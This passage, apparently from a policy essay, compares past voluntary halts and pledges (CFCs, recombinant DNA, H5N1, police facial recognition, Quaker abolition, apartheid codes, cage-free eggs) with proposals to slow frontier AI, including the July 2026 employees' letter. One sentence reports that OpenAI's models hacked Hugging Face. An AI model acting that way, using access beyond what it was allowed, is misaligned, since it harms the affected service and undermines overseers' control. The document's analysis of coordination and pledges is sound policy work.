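A new framework for reviewing such research followed in 2017 (Reason, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes a stricter policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. They finished almost eleven months late, in July 2026, when NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the government would no longer fund dangerous experiments of this kind. By then the argument over the origins of COVID-19 had transformed the politics of the subject, so it would be hard to trace the ban to the 39 researchers.

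### Police facial recognition

Over four days in June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three technology companies restricted their facial recognition software. Researchers had found that such software often made more mistakes with darker faces, and civil liberties groups had been campaigning against police use of it. IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition software for a year, hoping to give Congress time to pass a law. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law based on human rights.

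IBM's withdrawal was unconditional. Microsoft's condition was unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether Congress has passed a law, but Microsoft would still have had to judge whether the law was good enough. None of the three was a major supplier to the police, and Microsoft said it was not selling them the technology, so the halts were weak costly signals. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, collected cases of abandoned AI systems and found that the reasons often had nothing to do with ethics. Such reasons might include cost, poor performance or a lack of customers.

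Two Democratic senators introduced a bill that month to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition. It did not pass, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. In May 2021, with its one-year moratorium almost over and still no federal law in place, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely.

Some states passed laws on facial recognition, but not always the kind the companies had suggested. Washington had already passed a law in March 2020, with Microsoft's support, that allowed police to use it under certain conditions. Vermont prohibited most police use that October, and Maine limited it in 2021. Virginia imposed strict limits on local police in 2021 and relaxed them the next year. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2019, so the push for restrictions began before the companies joined it.

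Police forces could still buy facial recognition from other companies, including Clearview AI, which compares faces with billions of photographs collected from websites, and large specialists such as NEC and Idemia. Stopping would have lost these companies more sales, and continuing posed less risk to their reputations. IBM's pledge was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company signed a contract with the British government for a system that matches suspects' fingerprints and photographs, and said the contract was consistent with its pledge.

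### Triggers, substitutes, rivals and evidence

| Case | Condition | Who judged it | Rivals | Law or rules | Pledge's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Stop if reputable evidence shows harm | DuPont | Some followed in 1988, mostly without dates | Aerosol ban, then a treaty ending production | Small for the aerosol ban, moderate for the full phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA | Resume when risks are understood or contained | The scientists, then the NIH | All observed the halt | Funding rules and local ordinances, but no federal statute | Large for the rules, mixed for a statute |
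| H5N1 | Resume after 60 days, later when governments set safety conditions | The researchers, after reviews by some governments | The leading groups joined | Funding rules, then a government halt in 2014 | Modest |
| Facial recognition | Resume after a year (Amazon) or a national law (Microsoft) | The companies | Specialist vendors kept selling | State and city laws, but not the federal law the companies wanted | Small |

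DuPont kept working until someone could show that its product was harmful, so it continued while the evidence was uncertain. The biologists of 1974 instead stopped at once and set conditions for resuming, which made waiting the default. Most AI developers' pledges to pause if a model reaches a danger threshold resemble DuPont's, with the added difficulty that a company's tests may never clearly show whether its model has crossed that threshold. A developer could copy the biologists by stopping each time it finished a model and resuming only after an agreed review.

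One weakness of the biologists' approach is that people who stop their work become impatient. Support for the Asilomar agreements was fading within about 16 months, and the flu researchers wanted to resume before two of the main countries had decided on their rules. An AI company that stops until Congress acts might wait much longer, as Amazon found.

Companies restrained themselves most easily when they had a substitute. Johnson Wax could use another propellant, and DuPont hoped to sell more expensive chemicals. AI developers have no obvious equivalent. The closest might be a model with much better safeguards that costs more to run, which customers would choose only if the law kept cheaper and more dangerous models off the market. A developer that led in building such a model might support a law for the same reason DuPont supported the treaty.

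Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The two halts by scientists did hold better than the one in facial recognition. However, scientists also compete fiercely, and much of the difference may come from whether others could continue the work. Only a few groups were doing the most worrying flu experiments, and most recombinant DNA researchers depended on the NIH for money, whereas the police could choose among many facial recognition vendors. Frontier AI has about as many leading developers as the CFC industry had major producers, which should make a joint halt easier to arrange, but no single funder can cut off all of them.

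Evidence from outside DuPont also mattered a great deal. The company's scientists had warned of ozone loss in 1986, but it promised a full phase-out only after an international panel published measurements that its rivals, customers and regulators could all see. The panel included a DuPont scientist, so the company could not easily dismiss its work. AI does not yet have a panel quite like this. METR's evaluators can see a lot at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. A closer equivalent would be a panel with access to every frontier developer and the right to publish its findings.

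These four cases are a biased sample because people remember famous halts. Chappidi and Singh note that researchers know little about systems that organisations abandon before release, since outsiders rarely hear of them. The same is probably true of promises that companies quietly dropped or whose conditions nobody checked. DuPont's promise might have been one of them if three senators had not remembered it 13 years later. To estimate how often such promises lead to laws, a researcher would need a list of promises compiled before anyone knew their outcomes.

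## How commitments by prominent people and firms spread in past movements

Many of the thousands of people and firms that joined the campaigns against slavery, apartheid and battery cages waited to see what others would do before committing themselves. Sociologists' and economists' models of this behavior help explain why some commitments spread quickly while others that seem just as popular do not spread at all.

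### How one person can stop a cascade

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs. A worker, for example, risks less by striking when many colleagues have already walked out. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

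His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with the first person, because nobody would be willing to be the second rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

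A failed pledge does not necessarily mean that nobody else wanted to join. In an extreme case, 100 people might each be willing to act as soon as one other person did, yet none would act because nobody was willing to go first.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) models people who sometimes act before their threshold is reached, or fail to act after it. At one of the levels of randomness used in the paper, a person one participant short of their threshold has about a 45% chance of joining in each round, and a person 20 short has about a 2% chance. In the crowd that stalled, two people are now one short, so one of them will probably join soon and the riot will continue. A little randomness made the simulated outcomes more predictable, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. A movement of thousands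 should therefore depend less on any one member than an agreement among six companies does.

### Views that people hide

People may also keep quiet about what they want. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes people's private preferences from the ones they express in public. In his model of revolutions, one person's support is too small to affect the outcome, so people weigh only the effect on their reputation against the discomfort of pretending.

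Suppose an official who speaks out against a policy loses 10 points of reputation, minus 1 point for each colleague who has already spoken. An official who would lose 7 points of self-respect by staying silent will speak once four colleagues have, while one who would lose only 3 will wait for eight. People who hide their preferences therefore have thresholds like those in Granovetter's model, and a few early speakers can reveal opposition that others didn't know existed.

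Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in spring 1978 that it would succeed. Afterwards, many people thought the Shah's fall had been inevitable. Kuran's account also helps to explain how a prominent person's commitment makes it politically safer for people who already agree to say so. But researchers can rarely measure hidden preferences in advance, so the theory is more useful for explaining surprises afterwards than for predicting them.

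Threshold models have predicted norm change well in the laboratory, where researchers know participants' preferences. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), such a model correctly predicted whether a norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived. The participants who started a change tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conformity more.

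### How large a committed minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many determined people it takes to overturn an established habit in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed each pair a face, which both had to name. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices, and each group quickly settled on one name.

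The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up 21% or less of the total, and they failed to spread the new name. By the last round, an average of 6% of the other participants were using it. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most participants switched. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

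A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why the change is so abrupt. In this version, people remember their last 12 partners and switch if more than half used the new name. When confederates make up 15% of the group, only about one person in 1,500 will, by chance, have had at least seven of them among those 12 partners. At 25%, about one in 70 will. Each person who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

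Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that the threshold depends on people's memories and on who interacts with whom. The result is also hard to apply to companies for a more basic reason. Participants had no reason to care which name won, so they benefited from switching once enough others had. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, however many others cooperate. The confederates also never gave up, unlike a company that withdraws its pledge when its rivals don't follow.

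People have sometimes used pledges to make it easier to break with a custom. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes how China's Manchu rulers tried from 1665 onwards to abolish the binding of girls' feet, but the custom survived until the early 20th century and then disappeared within about 30 years. Parents had feared that a daughter with natural feet would not find a husband. Reformers set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Every family that joined gave the other families' daughters one more possible husband, which made the promise easier to keep.

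### Quakers against slavery

Pennsylvania Quakers took 88 years to go from first protesting slavery to expelling slaveholders. In 1688 four German Quakers petitioned against slavery, but the Yearly Meeting, which governed Quakers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, declined to judge the question. It reasoned that slavery had "so general a relation to many other parts", according to minutes quoted in Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* (1843). Quakers elsewhere also owned slaves, and the Philadelphia meeting did not want to act alone. The petition had almost no immediate effect, according to Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting*, though at least 15 similar statements had appeared in Britain and America by 1750.

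In 1696 the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. Quakers in nearby Chester asked for stronger rules in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. The Yearly Meeting repeatedly hesitated, and in 1712 it asked Quakers in London to consult those in the other American colonies. It also complained that other traders had arrived "over whom we had no gospel authority". The Quakers could discipline their own members, but they needed a law to stop anyone else. Pennsylvania put a tax of £20 on each imported slave, but Queen Anne annulled it.

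In 1716 the Yearly Meeting asked Quakers to avoid buying newly imported slaves, adding that this was "only caution and not censure". From 1743 local meetings had to report regularly on whether their members were importing slaves or buying imported ones, though there was not yet any serious penalty. In 1758 the Yearly Meeting barred Quakers who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its leadership and sent committees to persuade slaveholders to free the people they held. It banned buying and selling slaves in 1774. In 1776, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery*, it told local meetings to disown, or expel, members who refused to free their slaves.

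The minutes show that Quakers in Chester had been pressing their leaders on slavery since before John Woolman was born, and the leaders slowly followed. Woolman, who had been campaigning since his employer asked him in 1742 to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman, persuaded a church that was already moving against slavery. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) instead credits the turning point to his troubled conscience. Expulsion made the commitment hold because Quakers usually married and worshipped with each other and often did business together, so an expelled member lost a great deal.

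Pennsylvania passed its Gradual Abolition Act on 1 March 1780, less than four years after the Quakers' decision. Children born to enslaved mothers after that date would be free only after serving until they were 28, which meant 1808 at the earliest. People already in slavery stayed enslaved unless their owners failed to register them. The Quaker campaigner Anthony Benezet lobbied for the act, but Quakers had lost most of their political power by then, and its main sponsor, George Bryan, was a Presbyterian. The Quakers had shown that a community could give up slavery, and the American Revolution had made liberty a popular cause, but it is hard to say which mattered more to the legislators.

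### The British sugar boycott

From 1783, a group of six British Quakers placed articles against the slave trade in newspapers, often anonymously. *Moral Commerce*, a history of boycotts of goods made by slaves, cites the historian Christopher Brown's view that they were trying to create the appearance of a public consensus over two years before one existed. In Kuran's model, that appearance could encourage people who privately opposed the trade to say so.

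In April 1791 the House of Commons heavily defeated a bill to abolish the slave trade. That July the printer William Fox published a pamphlet urging people to give up sugar and rum from the West Indies. He calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent one person's enslavement or murder by abstaining for 21 months. This was a good argument for starting a boycott, because it gave families who accepted it a reason to give up sugar even if nobody else did. Printers produced an estimated 250,000 copies within about two years, and between 300,000 and nearly 500,000 people, about 3% to 5% of Britain's population, stopped eating sugar grown by slaves.

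The Commons voted in 1792 to abolish the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords postponed the measure, according to a chronology by the Sentience Institute. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807, or slavery in most of the empire until 1833. The sugar boycott may have helped win the 1792 vote, but Parliament also received hundreds of petitions that year. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson had hoped that people who gave up sugar would be more willing to sign them. Public pressure clearly moved Parliament, although a small group of organisers had done much to create that pressure.

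The boycott of slave-grown sugar faded during the 1790s, as war with revolutionary France made reformers look disloyal. Unlike the Quakers' rules on slaveholding, it had no way to keep people committed after their first enthusiasm passed. Nobody could check whether families had gone back to sugar, or expel them if they had.

### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, became the first Black director of General Motors in 1971. He urged the company to leave South Africa, where the apartheid system separated people by race and denied the Black majority the vote, but the board refused. In March 1977 he and 12 large American companies announced a code of conduct for their South African operations. The companies pledged to desegregate their workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train and promote Black employees, and help improve their housing and schooling.

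More than 100 companies eventually signed the Sullivan Principles. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the signatories every year, mainly on what they reported about themselves. Sullivan didn't have to punish companies himself, because some universities, churches and pension funds would sell their shares in those that had not signed or had received poor grades.

The companies were responding to existing pressure. Activists had wanted American businesses to leave South Africa since the 1960s, and their campaign grew after police shot schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976. Many activists opposed the code because it gave companies a respectable reason to stay in the country, where they could desegregate their canteens and still pay taxes to the apartheid government.

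President Reagan also used the code to resist a stronger measure. In September 1985, with Congress close to passing sanctions, he issued a milder executive order. It denied American companies government help with exports if they had at least 25 employees in South Africa and did not follow employment principles similar to the code's. The order held off the sanctions bill for about a year. In October 1986, after nearly two years of protests and arrests outside the South African embassy in Washington, Congress overrode Reagan's veto of the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act by 313 votes to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate.

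The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 required American employers with more than 25 workers in South Africa to follow a code much like the Sullivan Principles, which companies had adopted voluntarily just under ten years earlier and had shown to be workable. The act also banned new American investment and many imports, which the companies had never offered to give up. Those bans came more from campaigners' demands than from the code.

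In 1985 Sullivan set a two-year deadline for ending apartheid. When it passed, in June 1987, he called on all American companies to leave South Africa within nine months and on the United States to stop trading with it. He believed the code had improved conditions for Black workers but had not ended apartheid. Many of the remaining companies stayed and continued the programme without him. The deadline bound only Sullivan, because the companies had promised to treat their workers fairly but had never promised to leave.

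### Cage-free eggs

A hen in a conventional American battery cage has less space than a sheet of office paper. In 2008 Californians voted by 63% to 37% to require that, from 2015, hens have enough room to turn around and spread their wings. Most company pledges came later. In September 2015 McDonald's promised to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and more than 200 American companies soon made similar promises, mostly with 2025 deadlines. Campaign groups negotiated with companies and publicly attacked those that refused. Each new pledge made it harder for the next company to argue that switching was impossible.

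Voters in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018 approved bans on selling eggs from caged hens. By the early 2020s, about ten states had restricted cages or the eggs produced in them. Some egg producers supported state rules once they expected to have to change anyway. In Arizona, for example, the state's largest egg producer backed a cage-free rule partly to avoid a stricter ballot measure.

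McDonald's finished its American switch to cage-free eggs in early 2024, ahead of schedule. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, has reported that companies around the world kept about nine in ten of the pledges whose deadlines had passed. But that figure counts pledges rather than eggs, so it can be high even if a few large companies fail. If nine restaurant chains that each use 1 million eggs keep their pledges and a supermarket that sells 100 million does not, 90% of the pledges have been kept but only about 8% of the eggs are cage-free. Some large American supermarkets did fall behind. Kroger, for instance, replaced its goal of selling only cage-free eggs by 2025 with a goal of about 70% by 2030. Still, the cage-free share of American hens rose from well under a tenth before the pledges to about 40% in 2024.

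Deadlines made the pledges easier to enforce, because campaigners knew when to start asking questions and could resume protests against companies that were late. State laws also kept companies that honored their pledges from losing customers in those states to competitors selling cheaper eggs. As in South Africa, companies acted under pressure, and California's first vote came seven years before McDonald's made its pledge.

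### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than people's ability to control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress if necessary. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

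Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count of the signatures made on the first evening.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers come from LinkedIn and are approximate. These shares are all well below 25%, but Centola's result does not imply that the letter was bound to fail. His confederates used the new name in every round, whereas the signatories did not change how they worked.

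Kuran's account fits the letter better. The Decoder reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter's main value was making people aware that they shared a need for coordination. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to see a consensus across the companies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about how people would handle AI, largely because of the letter. But nobody had privately surveyed the same employees beforehand, so it is unclear how many had been hiding their views and how many had changed their minds after the hacking.

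Dario Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, so it was not simply pressure on executives from below. Employees at either company took little risk by signing a letter that their leaders supported. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta. The company's chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for talking about doom, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

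The signatories also wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed as viemccoy did not want development to stop. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The more than 1,200 signatures therefore show wide support for having the option to slow down, but not how many people would support using it or under what conditions.

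The vagueness was partly deliberate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter played down the danger and should have asked for the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed about the danger but thought many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". The Quakers made a similar choice in 1716, when they settled for a caution that slaveholding members could accept, and they took another 60 years to turn it into a rule with a serious penalty.

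Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a blunter objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is fair to Amodei, who runs Anthropic and could slow its work himself, but less fair to a junior researcher, whose refusal to work would barely slow a company down. An earlier letter shows what employees can achieve by threatening to quit. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Those employees had a specific demand, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

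The 2026 letter was addressed to a government, which could ignore it without losing any staff. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters made it politically easier for them to take a wider range of actions. Another doubted that the letter would change American policy. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes argue that agreement among experts is not enough without organised voters. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them about AI but wanted more public support. They were raising money for their own campaign group, so they had reason to stress this, but the histories of slavery and apartheid support their argument, because in both cases a public campaign pushed legislators further than prominent people's commitments had.

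### A pledge by researchers to stop work together

Researchers could also make a conditional pledge without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that each researcher promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if at least a certain number of employees at every frontier developer make the same promise. During the pause, they could take leave or do only safety research. A moratorium by biologists on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, inspired the proposal. The first step would be a survey to find out whether anyone would sign. Nobody is known to have put the pledge into practice.

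A secure website would check that signatories worked where they claimed and keep their names secret until enough people had signed. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company. Researchers could then learn how many colleagues shared their view before taking any public risk, which addresses the problem Kuran describes.

A conditional pledge can also help a group like Granovetter's crowd to act. Nobody in that crowd would be the second to act, but all 100 would act if they knew the other 99 would. If each person privately wrote down their threshold, an organiser could see this and ask everyone to start at once. The researchers' pledge would set the same threshold for everybody, so it would lose people who wanted more participants. Letting each person choose their own threshold would avoid this, but the rules would be harder to explain.

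The requirement to reach the number at every developer is a bigger weakness. The proposal suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If a fifth of the people who signed the July letter on its first day also agreed to stop work, that would be about 109 people at Anthropic, 70 at OpenAI and 40 at Google. If the pledge needed 50 from each, the shortfall at Google alone would prevent it from taking effect. xAI was missing from the letter, so too few of its staff might join even if the number were much lower. Researchers in China might face scrutiny from their government as well as from their employers.

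Researchers would also risk far more by stopping work than they did by signing the letter. They could lose their pay or their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Because of these risks, even a few hundred signatures on the pledge would be stronger evidence of fear than the 1,224 on the letter. The proposal also argues that a failure to attract signatures would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act, but legislators could just as easily conclude that the researchers were not very worried.

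The proposal would not force people to keep their word once enough had signed, and it would let them withdraw if their circumstances changed. The site would publish the names when the condition was met, so anyone who kept working would face embarrassment, but no group could expel them as the Quakers expelled slaveholders. One commenter pointed out that a walkout would achieve little if progress depended more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.
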